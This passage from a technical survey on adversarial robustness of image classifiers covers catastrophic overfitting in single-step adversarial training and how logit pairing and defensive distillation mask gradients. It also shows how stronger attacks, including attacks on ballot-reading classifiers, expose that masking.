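With τ below 1, the penalty discourages a peak in the loss between the image and the full step. On MNIST, a network trained without the penalty on FGSM examples of both sizes classified only 0.63 percent of images correctly against 100-step PGD, compared with 82.88 percent when the penalty was added. More varied training examples were therefore not enough without a constraint on the shape of the loss. On CIFAR-10, this penalty kept accuracy against PGD at 40.13 percent. Penalizing the distance between the outputs for FGSM and R+FGSM examples instead raised it to 49.07 percent, slightly above the PGD-trained network.

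### How the full step comes to overshoot

A simple model shows how training can create the peak. Let a be the size of the step along the signed gradient, in brightness steps. Near the image, the change in the loss is approximately

ΔL(a) = s·a − ½·c·a²

where s is the slope at the image and c is the rate at which the slope decreases along the path. If c is positive, the loss peaks at a = s/c and returns to its starting value at a = 2s/c. The table uses invented numbers, with a slope of 0.2 and a budget of 8.

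| Curvature c | Position of the peak | Rise in loss at the peak | Change in loss at the full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | +1.60 |
| 0.02 | 10, outside the budget | +1.00 | +0.96 |
| 0.04 | 5 | +0.50 | +0.32 |
| 0.06 | 3.3 | +0.33 | −0.32 |

FGSM training can lower the loss at the full step by increasing c, which leaves the gradient at the image unchanged. Once the peak is inside the budget, the full step overshoots it, and the network trains on an example with a lower loss than others on the same path. In the last row, the altered image is even easier to classify than the original.

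Training on these mild examples barely lowers the loss at the peak. It can also distort the surface further, because the weights keep adapting to points beyond the peak. The next FGSM step then produces even milder examples on the more distorted surface. PGD takes smaller steps, so it can stop at the peak or turn towards a higher loss elsewhere.

Kim, Lee and Lee called the result decision boundary distortion. The decision boundary is the border between regions that the network assigns to different classes. According to *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022), they found that a network could seem robust to a perturbation of the maximum size yet fail against a smaller one. The 2022 paper reports the same distortion in its own FGSM-trained network. On a slice that records predicted classes, the distortion appears as a strip of misclassified points between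 the image and the FGSM example, both of which the network classifies correctly.

In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli drew cross-sections of the decision boundary at successive batches before and after the collapse. They found that small perturbations became stronger attacks than large ones, and suggested that a new boundary forms around the perturbed points so that the network can classify them correctly. Teymourian and colleagues call the same pattern epsilon overfitting, because the network does well only at particular step sizes. In one of their networks, accuracy was low even after a step of 6/255 against the gradient, although such a step would make the image easier to classify if the loss were linear.

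The collapse depends on both the training images and the step size. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided CIFAR-10 into subsets by the size of the input gradient and trained networks on each subset with random-start FGSM. As the step size grew, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first. These networks' loss was highest in the middle of the perturbation budget, as in the simple model.

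### Curvature as the cause: gradient alignment

Since FGSM depends on the loss being close to linear, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the gradient changes between an image and a random point nearby:

gradient alignment = average over (x, y) and η of cos(∇ₓL(x, y), ∇ₓL(x + η, y))

Here η again has random entries between −ε and ε. The value is 1 if the loss is linear within the budget and close to 0 if the two gradients are nearly orthogonal. Unlike a slice, this measure does not depend on a choice of axes, and averaging it over a test set makes it less dependent on the choice of image. However, it doesn't show where the loss is high.

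In the ResNet-18 that collapsed around epoch 23, gradient alignment dropped sharply at the same time as accuracy against PGD. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5 percent above the loss under FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that the loss of local linearity is the main reason FGSM training fails. They also produced the failure in a network with a single convolutional layer, where one filter could make the loss highly nonlinear near the image, so the failure does not require a deep network.

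Wong and his coauthors had suggested that a random start helps by making the training examples more diverse, since plain FGSM only uses the corners of the budget, where every pixel value moves by the full amount. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples pushed out to the corners, and found that corners are harmless as long as a multi-step attack chooses them. Robust accuracy was 50.64 percent, compared with 50.48 percent for ordinary PGD training and 0.00 percent for FGSM training without early stopping.

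Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. For d pixel values, they proved that the average Euclidean length is at most

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε))

With a random start and α = 1.25ε, the expected ℓ2 norm of the FGSM perturbation is about 0.89·√d·ε. At a budget of 8/255, the random start therefore has roughly the same effect as shortening the plain FGSM step to 7/255, which improves the linear approximation. Training with plain FGSM steps of that size and early stopping gave 45.35 percent robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60 percent with a random start. Full-size plain steps gave 36.35 percent.

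Andriushchenko and Flammarion provided the strongest evidence that curvature is a cause of catastrophic overfitting. They added a term called GradAlign to the training objective to reward high gradient alignment, and FGSM training no longer collapsed, even at larger perturbation budgets. Preventing the curvature was therefore enough to prevent the failure in their experiments. The experiments don't explain why training moves towards a curved surface when it does, since alignment and accuracy fell together at the resolution of their plots.

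### Adversarial examples that lower the loss

A later account looks at the individual training examples. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024), Lin, Yu and Liu introduced the term abnormal adversarial example for one whose loss falls when the attack should have raised it:

L(x + η + δ, y) < L(x + η, y)

This is the situation in the last row of the table above. Checking for it only requires measuring the loss at two points on a path that training already computes.

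The doctoral thesis *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) follows these abnormal examples through a training run with random-start FGSM at a budget of 16/255. The network collapsed in epoch 9. A few abnormal examples existed before that, and plots from epoch 8 show that the loss was more nonlinear around them than around normal ones. Their number grew to 19 times the earlier level in epoch 9 and about 66 times in epoch 10. Within epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 weight updates, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

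Lin treats curvature as both a cause and a result, because a slightly distorted surface produces abnormal examples and training on them distorts it further. One piece of evidence is that the attack's effect on the network's outputs grew sharply for abnormal examples one epoch before it did for normal ones. Lin also removed the abnormal examples from training, which delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. The abnormal examples therefore speed up the distortion, but it can grow without them.

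The definition also misses the early part of the overshoot. At a curvature of 0.04 in the table, the full step has already passed the peak, but the loss is still higher than at the start, so the example counts as normal. That may be why Teymourian and colleagues found that the share of abnormal examples changed later than gradient-based measures.

Lin's remedy penalizes the number of abnormal examples and the unusual changes in their outputs. Lin reports in the thesis that it consistently prevented the collapse, but it has done less well in tests by others. When Teymourian and colleagues used it to train a network on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.89 percent. They used one published configuration for all data sets, which may have put the method at a disadvantage. But when they searched over settings themselves, they found no configuration of any earlier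 method that did well on PathMNIST without losing much performance elsewhere.

### Curvature as an early warning: SORA

Teymourian and colleagues wanted a warning that would come before robustness disappeared and would cost almost nothing. Their measure, PertAlign, is the cosine between the input gradients at the start and at the end of the attack step:

PertAlign = cos(∇ₓL(x′, y), ∇ₓL(x′ + δ, y))

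Here x′ is the image after the random start. Training already computes the first gradient to make the adversarial example. The second is a by-product of the weight update once backpropagation continues to the input layer. For a small step of size α in direction v, they derived

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖h⊥‖²

where h is Hv/‖g‖, g is the gradient, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to g. PertAlign thus measures how far the gradient turns during the step. It can stay high while the gradient merely shrinks, so it does not measure every kind of curvature that leads to a peak.

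In a published run of FGSM training, PertAlign began to drop at batch 3,775, and the accuracies against FGSM and PGD did not visibly separate until around batch 3,825. Gradient alignment began to fall at the same batch as PertAlign, so PertAlign's advantage in that run was that it takes less computation. The surface began to curve about 50 batches before robustness fell, so the curvature in that run was not just an after-effect of the lost robustness.

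SORA, the training method built on this idea, uses a related quantity to choose the step size. For a quadratic loss, the peak along the signed gradient p lies at

α* = α / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁)

where g′ is the gradient after a step of size α. The fraction compares the slope at the end of the step with the slope at the start. In the table's row with c = 0.04, the slope falls from 0.20 at the image to −0.12 at the full step, so the fraction is −0.6. The formula gives 8/1.6 = 5, exactly where the peak is.

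In practice, SORA uses a cruder version that replaces the α in the numerator with a constant, averages the fraction over recent batches, and caps the step at twice the budget. It also gives each pixel value its own random step between zero and the chosen size. Because the estimate comes from earlier batches, SORA bases a single step size on the network's recent state and does not locate the peak for each image.

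The results support adaptive steps more clearly on medical images than on CIFAR-10. On PathMNIST, the full SORA method reached 45.56 percent accuracy against ten-step PGD, but only 17.23 percent without the step-size rule. Removing the random sampling barely changed accuracy, which was 45.35 percent. On CIFAR-10, SORA chose the largest permitted step almost throughout training. Teymourian and colleagues take this to mean that the loss stayed nearly linear, so the rule had little to correct. SORA's success on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence that adjusting to curvature prevented a collapse.

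### Curvature as a symptom: drift in the weights

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, traces the failure to the model's weights. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved two versions every 100 batches, one with the current weights and one with a moving average of the weights from earlier batches.

Between two consecutive checkpoints, the current network's accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44 to 11 percent, while its accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73 to 80 percent. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The averaged network kept 44 to 46 percent accuracy against PGD and a cosine of at least 0.75. Pan had to recompute the averaged network's normalization statistics on training images before measuring this, because without that step the network performed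 no better than chance.

Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the attack at each point. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69 to 77 percent along this line, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5 percent and was no lower for the collapsed network. Pan argues that the training loss therefore neither drives the weights into the collapsed region nor brings them back. Random variation between batches carries them there, and averaging cancels much of that variation. On this account, the distorted input loss surface is a result of this drift, not its cause.

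This is hard to reconcile with the run in which accuracy against FGSM doubled at the collapse, since such a jump would normally come with a much lower loss on FGSM examples. Pan's use of label smoothing may explain part of the difference. Label smoothing assigns some of the target probability to the wrong classes, which keeps the loss well above zero even for a perfect classifier. If the measured loss included this smoothing, a change of a few percent in the loss could accompany a large change in accuracy.

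By Pan's own account, random drift also fails to explain plain FGSM training. The argument for averaging assumes that the drift has no persistent direction, and Pan writes that this assumption fails for plain FGSM, where the average eventually follows the weights. If FGSM training rewards overshooting, the drift should have a persistent direction. The measurements show that a robust and a collapsed network can lie close together at almost the same training loss, but not that chance alone takes the weights from one to the other.

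Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average when accuracy against PGD on held-out images drops more than 8 points below its best value. It is used with a different single-step method that also penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and altered images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, but none of the four runs with resets did, and those averaged 50.45 percent accuracy under AutoAttack. Only one of those four runs triggered a reset, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53 percent. In the run that triggered a reset, resetting at a fixed epoch worked almost as well, which suggests that the recovery came from the averaged weights.

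Even if drift starts the process, the change in the gradient is still a useful warning sign. Over three runs, the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction dropped from 0.79 to 0.32 in the 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. A plot made once per epoch would usually miss this period.

The collapse can also appear at different times in slices around different images. About 16 percent of the initially robust images became vulnerable at least 100 batches before the median image did, and these tended to be images the network had classified by a small margin.

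A multi-step attack can also be an unreliable check on such plots. After the collapse, the accuracy of Pan's network against PGD with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86 percent, making the network appear more robust, but PGD with ten steps defeated it.

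## Logit pairing: bumpy surfaces with and without real robustness

Ten steps of PGD exposed the collapse in Pan's network, but ten steps can be too few. In 2018, a family of defenses called logit pairing did well against PGD with 10 to 40 steps. Two other teams then attacked networks with these defenses using more steps and better settings, and most of the robustness disappeared. Both teams also plotted the loss and found bumpy surfaces, but one of the networks with a distorted surface kept most of its accuracy.

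Logits are the scores that a classifier gives to the classes before the softmax. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty to training that grows with the difference between the logits of two images. Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) compares each image xᵢ with an adversarial version x̃ᵢ:

J + λ · average over i of ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)‖²

Here f gives the logits, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and J is the usual adversarial training loss. With the penalty, the network learns from the correct class and also from the fact that the two images are versions of the same picture.

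Clean logit pairing (CLP) needs no adversarial examples. It compares two unaltered training images, xᵢ and xⱼ, picked at random and usually from different classes:

J_clean + λ · average over pairs of ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)‖²

Kannan and her coauthors included CLP to find out how much the penalty contributes by itself, and its high accuracy surprised them. They suspected that the network was learning to keep its logits small, so they also tried penalizing the size of the logits directly, which they called logit squeezing. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, write its loss as

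J_clean + β · ‖z‖

where z contains all the logits for a batch of images. The best results with CLP and squeezing depended on adding Gaussian noise to the training images. On MNIST, noise alone raised accuracy against PGD from almost zero to about 25 percent.

On ImageNet, ALP had a reported accuracy of 27.9 percent against targeted attacks (which aim for a particular wrong class) with a budget of 16/255 and at most ten steps, compared with 3.9 percent for adversarial training without pairing. On MNIST, logit squeezing had a reported accuracy of 86.4 percent against 40-step PGD, not far below the 93.2 percent of adversarial training, and it took far less computation.

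### Why small logits are not enough

Shafahi and his coauthors give a formula that helps explain what smaller logits can and cannot do. If the logits were linear functions of the pixels, the change needed to move an image from its correct class y to another class k would be

ε ≈ (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁

The numerator is the correct class's lead, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which an attacker can reduce it. With a lead of 10 and a rate of 1 per brightness step, the attacker needs 10 steps. Halving every logit halves both the lead and the rate, so the attacker still needs 10 steps. Logit squeezing therefore helps only if it shrinks the gradients by a larger factor than the lead.

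The formula uses the gradients at the image, and the penalty applies only to training images and their noisy copies. A network could keep the penalty low by flattening its logits near those images while leaving them steep farther away, and the formula would then overestimate its robustness. Shafahi and his coauthors mention attacks that use a random first step to "escape the flattened region".

ALP also squeezes the logits, as Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, showed by expanding the penalty:

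‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² = ‖f(x)‖² − 2·f(x)·f(x̃) + ‖f(x̃)‖²

The first and last terms penalize large logits, and only the middle one rewards similarity. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ALP reduced the variance of the logits from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding squeezing alone to adversarial training produced slightly more than half of ALP's gain against ten-step PGD.

### More steps against the ImageNet network

Engstrom and colleagues attacked an ImageNet network that Kannan's team had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the team's evaluation code lowered accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 PGD steps and a budget of 16/255, they made the network classify 98.6 percent of images as a randomly chosen target class. It classified only 0.6 percent correctly, compared with the claimed 27.9 percent. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1 percent.

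When Engstrom and his coauthors contacted Kannan's team, the team acknowledged the result but replied that the published figures came from different models, which it had not released. The architectures also differed, since the 27.9 percent figure was for an Inception v3 and the released network was a ResNet. The released network's classification loss used only unaltered images, whereas Kannan's team mainly recommended a mixture of unaltered and adversarial ones. The attack therefore shows that the released network was not robust, but not how the unreleased models would have done.

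Engstrom and his coauthors plotted slices of the loss along the signed gradient and a Rademacher vector. The slices showed bumps around some images and a lower loss close to them. They also tracked the loss through each step of the PGD attack, which generally took longer to succeed on the ALP network than on an ordinary one. These curves are better evidence than the slices that the surface slowed the attack, because they follow the path PGD took.

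The training objective may explain the bumps. The pairing term compares the logits of an image with those of an adversarial example that the attack computes from the current weights. The term can be small because the logits are stable or because the loss surface weakens the attack, as at the degenerate minimum in single-step training. Engstrom and his coauthors pointed out that the method also departs from worst-case training by including the classification loss on unaltered images and by using targeted attacks, which do not look for the highest loss on the correct class. They did not test which of these features caused the bumps.

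### Step sizes and restarts

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues examined all three methods on several data sets. Kannan's team had not released any CLP or squeezing networks, so Mosbach's team trained their own. They plotted the loss on planes through test images, using two random sign vectors as axes. They scaled each vector to half the budget on MNIST, which keeps the whole plot within the budget, and to the full budget on CIFAR-10, which puts the corners of the plot outside it.

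Many of these surfaces had several local maxima, points where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but may not be the highest within the budget. PGD with small steps tends to climb to the nearest maximum and stay there. Larger steps can carry it over a narrow bump, and a new random start can put it on the slope of a higher maximum.

The default attack on MNIST took 40 steps of 2.55 brightness levels each, with a budget of 76.5. Mosbach and his coauthors tried a grid of step sizes and step counts and found that the attack worked better with more and larger steps. Their strongest attack took 200 steps of size 50 from each of 10,000 random starts, and they counted an image as misclassified if any run succeeded. Trying so many settings is fair to the defense because a single success proves that an adversarial example exists.

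The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST test images. "Half" means half the images in the classification loss were adversarial, and "full" means all of them were.

| Training | Default PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, 10,000 starts | SPSA, one start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| ALP only | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
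| Adversarial, half | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| Adversarial, half, with ALP | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% | 95.1% |
| Adversarial, full | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| Adversarial, full, with ALP | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% | 95.7% |

For logit squeezing, the better step settings lowered accuracy by 31.6 percentage points, and the restarts lowered it by another 34.0. Neither change alone would have exposed how weak the network was. The adversarially trained networks also lost about 7 points in total, so some loss under a stronger attack is normal.

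To show why restarts mattered, Mosbach and his coauthors ran PGD on the CLP network from 10,000 starting points for individual images and plotted histograms of the loss it reached. They drew a line at ln 10, above which the network must misclassify the image. For some images, PGD crossed this line only from good starting points.

If one attack run on an image succeeds with probability p, R independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴿ. When p is 1 in 1,000, an evaluation with a single run would nearly always count the image as robust, and 100 runs would all fail about 90 percent of the time. The chance that 10,000 runs all fail is less than 1 in 20,000.

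The CLP results also suggest that p varies greatly between images. Tuned PGD with one start left 29.1 percent accuracy. If all images were equally hard to attack, three starts would have reduced this to about 2.5 percent, but 4.1 percent remained after 10,000 starts. The attack must therefore succeed from almost any start on many images but from very few starts on a minority. When accuracy levels off after a few restarts, the remaining images may still be vulnerable.

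### Attacks without gradients

The strongest MNIST attack could take up to two million gradient steps per image, compared with 40 for the default attack. In the code repository for the study, *evaluating logit pairing methods*, Mosbach and his coauthors asked for attacks that break these models with less computation.

The paper's own tests included SPSA, a gradient-free attack. SPSA estimates the slope of the loss by evaluating the loss at random nearby points, so it works even when backpropagation gives useless gradients. With one start, it left the squeezing network at 54.1 percent accuracy and the CLP network at 44.8 percent. Tuned PGD was stronger, even with one start instead of 10,000. SPSA can get stuck on the same bumps as PGD because it also climbs a local slope.

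Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, depends less on the local slope. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it helps the attack. *Square Attack* (2019) reports results on the same networks from a single run of up to 20,000 queries. On MNIST, accuracy fell to 6.1 percent for CLP and 2.6 percent for squeezing, and the squeezing result was lower than PGD had achieved with all its restarts. On CIFAR-10, PGD with 100 starts was stronger against squeezing, reducing accuracy to 1.7 percent, compared with 7.2 percent for Square Attack.

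These results also bear on a later claim by Shafahi and colleagues that heavier logit squeezing or label smoothing, combined with Gaussian noise, could match adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their networks kept about 50 percent accuracy against iterative attacks, compared with about 47 percent for adversarial training. One of their MNIST networks, with the same nominal squeezing weight and noise level that Mosbach and his coauthors used, kept 72.44 percent against 40-step PGD. Mosbach's network had a similar accuracy, 70.6 percent, before the stronger attack reduced it to 5.0 percent. The networks are not the same, so this does not refute the claim, but accuracy against 40-step PGD is weak support for it.

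### A distorted surface on a network that resists

For networks trained with ALP, a bumpy loss surface does not reliably indicate weakness. Mosbach and his coauthors published loss surfaces for the first eight test images on each of four networks, and the table compares these surfaces with the attack results. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation budget was 16/255, and the strongest attack used 400 steps and 100 starts.

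| Network | Surface on the random plane | Default PGD | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP, MNIST | Many local maxima | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| ALP only, MNIST | Local maximum at the image itself | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | Local maxima around some images | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP only, CIFAR-10 | Apparently suitable for gradient attacks | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |

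The MNIST network trained with ALP has a distorted surface, yet it lost no more accuracy than the adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the ALP surface looks much smoother, but the stronger attack cut accuracy by more than half. Almost all of that loss came from the new step settings, and the restarts removed only one more percentage point. The smoother surface was a fair guide to the small effect of restarts, but not to the network's robustness.

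One reason is that the number of bumps is unrelated to their height. As long as the loss stays below ln 2, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the classification is right however rough the surface is. A single broad hill that rises above ln 10 is much more dangerous than many small bumps below ln 2. Random axes also seldom point towards such a hill.

A bumpy surface is therefore a good reason to distrust a default attack and to try other step sizes, more steps and many restarts. The results of those attacks, rather than the bumps, indicate whether the network is weak. This applies to deterministic networks, since randomness in a defense can also make a surface look bumpy.

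A smooth loss surface does not show that a network is robust either. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) finds that label smoothing, which is closely related to logit squeezing, leads to smooth loss surfaces during training but can mask gradients and inflate measured robustness. In Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 tests, a network trained with label smoothing and no adversarial examples kept 34.4 percent accuracy against 20-step PGD but only 7.2 percent against 1,000 steps.

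### Whether ALP's gain was real

Mosbach and his coauthors left open whether ALP's small advantage was real robustness or an effect of the distorted surface. Real robustness is plausible even for the network without adversarial training. Its classification loss used only unaltered images, but the pairing term pulled the logits of adversarial images towards those of the originals. Since the network was learning to classify the originals correctly, this amounts to an indirect form of adversarial training.

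The MNIST advantage is too small to settle the question. Mosbach and his coauthors describe the 88.9 percent as a gain of 1.7 points over adversarial training alone, but that gain matches the result for the network that combined ALP with half-adversarial training, 89.9 percent against 88.2. The network with ALP only is ahead by 0.7 to 0.9 points, and with 1,000 test images the sampling error of each figure is about one point. Adding ALP to fully adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.0 to 85.7 percent.

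Results on other data sets were mixed. On CIFAR-10, ALP alone kept 10.7 percent accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3 percent for half-adversarial training. On Tiny ImageNet, ALP alone kept only 1.4 percent accuracy against attacks with random targets. On the same data set, adding ALP to half-adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 17.9 to 20.1 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 54.7 to 37.4 percent.

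Summers and Dinneen later compared ALP with PGD training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, this time training both networks only on adversarial examples. Under 1,000-step PGD, the ALP network was 48.3 percent accurate and the PGD-trained network 45.2 percent. Under SPSA, the figures were 46.1 and 45.4 percent. They concluded that ALP masks gradients in a way that even 1,000-step PGD does not reveal, but that part of its gain is real. The first conclusion has better support, because SPSA lowered the ALP network's accuracy by about two points without lowering the PGD-trained network's. The second rests on a lead of 0.7 points, measured on 1,000 images, where each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 1.6 points.

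## Saturated classifiers: when the surface is flat because the loss has rounded to zero

Logit pairing and logit squeezing keep a network's logits small, but very large gaps between logits can also mask gradients. The gaps can be so large that the computer rounds the loss to zero, and sometimes the gradient too. This state, called saturation, produces the flat surface described earlier, and gradient attacks can fail on it for purely numerical reasons. Masking can also occur without flatness, as it did in the adversarially trained Inception v3, whose gradient was larger than the ordinary network's.

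### Where the loss and the gradient reach zero

With two classes, the cross-entropy depends only on the gap g between the correct class's logit and the other logit:

L = ln(1 + exp(−g))

In exact arithmetic, the loss ln(1 + exp(−g)) is positive for every gap g. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, so adding a positive number no larger than 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) to 1 gives exactly 1. exp(−g) falls to 2⁻²⁴ at g = 24 · ln 2, or about 16.6. At larger gaps, the computer takes the logarithm of 1, and the computed loss is exactly zero.

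The term exp(−g) itself stays nonzero at much larger gaps, because floating-point numbers are far closer together near zero than near 1. It rounds to zero only when it falls to 2⁻¹⁵⁰, at a gap of about 104. Numbers below 2⁻¹²⁶, called subnormals, have fewer significant digits. Some hardware and software replace them with zero to save time, which lowers the limit to a gap of about 87.

*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) explains why the gradient disappears in two stages. In exact arithmetic, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two logits have the same size and opposite signs. Standard software computes the correct class's derivative by subtracting 1 from its probability, so the result is zero once that probability rounds to 1. It computes the other derivative directly from exp(−g), which is still positive at that point.

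| Gap g | Computed loss | Derivative for the correct logit | Derivative for the other logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0067 | −0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻²² |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between the two thresholds, an attack still receives a gradient, but the half that comes from the correct class's logit is missing. FGSM and PGD use only the gradient's sign, so its tiny size does not matter, but the sign can be wrong. Suppose brightening a pixel by one step raises the correct class's logit by 2 and the other logit by 1. This widens the gap between them, so the attacker should darken the pixel. The remaining half of the gradient reflects only the rise in the other logit, so an attack that follows it brightens the pixel instead. Above the second threshold, the whole gradient is zero and neither attack moves the image.

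A loss plot therefore goes flat long before the gradient vanishes. With more classes, g becomes the correct logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. If nine other classes have equal logits, the correct logit must exceed theirs by about 18.8 before the loss rounds to zero. Lower precision makes the first threshold much lower. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, Barron and his coauthors put it at about 5.5, where the wrong classes still have a combined probability of 0.4 percent.

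### Defensive distillation

An early defense produced saturation by accident. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, changed the softmax by dividing every logit by a constant T, the temperature:

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Papernot and his coauthors first trained a network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training image. They then trained a second network of the same design on those probabilities, again at the high temperature, and set the temperature back to 1 when they used it. If the logits stay fixed, a high temperature makes the probabilities less sensitive to the input. They expected the second network's weights to preserve this lower sensitivity at a temperature of 1, although they wrote that this needed further analysis.

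Training can compensate for the division by enlarging the logits. To give one of two classes a probability of 99 percent, a network needs a gap of 4.6 between their logits at T = 1 but 460 at T = 100. The gap of 460 remains when the temperature goes back to 1, and exp(−460) rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the sum of the absolute values of the logits on MNIST averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

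Papernot and his coauthors tested the defense with an attack that changes a few pixels, at most 112, by a large amount. Distillation at T = 100 cut the attack's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 percent on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 percent on CIFAR-10. Across the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the average gradient size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 images on the distilled network, compared with 8 on the ordinary one. In the 32-bit arithmetic they used, a number that small is either subnormal or zero, but they saw the small gradients as evidence of a smoother model.

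In *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), Papernot and McDaniel claimed that defensive distillation also works against FGSM. Saturation would produce the same result.

Carlini and Wagner found a second weakness in the pixel attack. As first published, the attack used the gradients of the logits, which don't vanish under saturation. But it gave every change in a logit equal weight, even a change from −100 to −90 in a class whose probability stays practically zero. Larger logits made this problem worse. Papernot's team told Carlini and Wagner that, when attacking distilled networks, it had instead used the gradients of the softmax probabilities, which do vanish.

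Carlini and Wagner repaired the attack by taking the gradient of the probabilities after dividing the logits by T, which undoes the inflation. They also simplified the rule for choosing pixels and changed one pixel at a time instead of two. On the network distilled at T = 100, the new attack reached its target class for 96.4 percent of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded for 86 percent and needed 45 pixels. They had tuned the attack to distilled networks, so the comparison does not show that distillation weakened the network, but it shows no sign of added protection either.

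Their next paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reported attacks that succeeded on every image, with or without distillation. These attacks bypass the softmax and work on the logits. In the version that accepts any wrong class, the attacker minimizes

max(z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j, −κ)

where z_y is the correct class's logit and κ sets how decisively the wrong class must win. Adding the same number to every logit has no effect on this loss, and multiplying them all by 100 changes the length of its gradient but not the direction.

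### Ballot readers that nobody had defended

Saturation can also arise from ordinary training on an easy task. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Manicke and colleagues trained classifiers to decide whether a 40-by-50-pixel image of a ballot bubble is marked or blank. They used a linear support vector machine (SVM), three convolutional networks (SimpleCNN, VGG-16 and ResNet-20) and two vision transformers (CaiT and Twins). One training set had 42,679 clearly blank or filled bubbles. A larger set added 423,703 swatches, artificial marks close to the border between marked and blank.

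They ran 20 steps of PGD on three of the classifiers and checked whether the largest gradient entry was exactly zero. For ResNet-20 trained only on clear bubbles, the first gradient was zero for all 1,000 clear test images. For SimpleCNN trained the same way, it was zero for all 500 marked bubbles but none of the 500 blank ones. Those blank bubbles lie between the two thresholds. Their average probability of the wrong class was 1.4 × 10⁻²¹, which is much too small to affect a 32-bit loss but large enough to produce a nonzero gradient. The SVM had no zero gradients on the clear bubbles.

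Mahmood and his coauthors then worked through the last layer of a ResNet-20 by hand for two similar-looking marks. The gap was 97.8 for the first mark, which had a zero gradient, and 36.6 for the second, which had a nonzero gradient. At 97.8, exp(−g) is about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, which 32-bit arithmetic can hold only as a subnormal, so the gradient must have vanished because the system discarded subnormals or because a later multiplication made the number even smaller. The standard 32-bit loss is zero for both marks, so a loss plot would not show which one gives the attack a gradient.

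Such wide gaps may come from training that continues after a network has learned the data. Barron and his coauthors trained small networks on modular arithmetic with their corrected loss and found that the gap kept growing unless weight decay, which shrinks the weights towards zero, limited it. The ballot team trained SimpleCNN and ResNet-20 without weight decay.

### Restoring the attack with a different loss

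The main attack on the ballot classifiers was APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. AutoAttack can combine it with a loss called the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − max over j ≠ y of z_j) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The denominator makes the loss independent of the logits' scale, but with two classes there is no third logit, so the ballot team kept only the numerator, the logit gap with its sign reversed. Dropping the denominator should do little harm in an ℓ∞ attack, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number leaves its signs unchanged.

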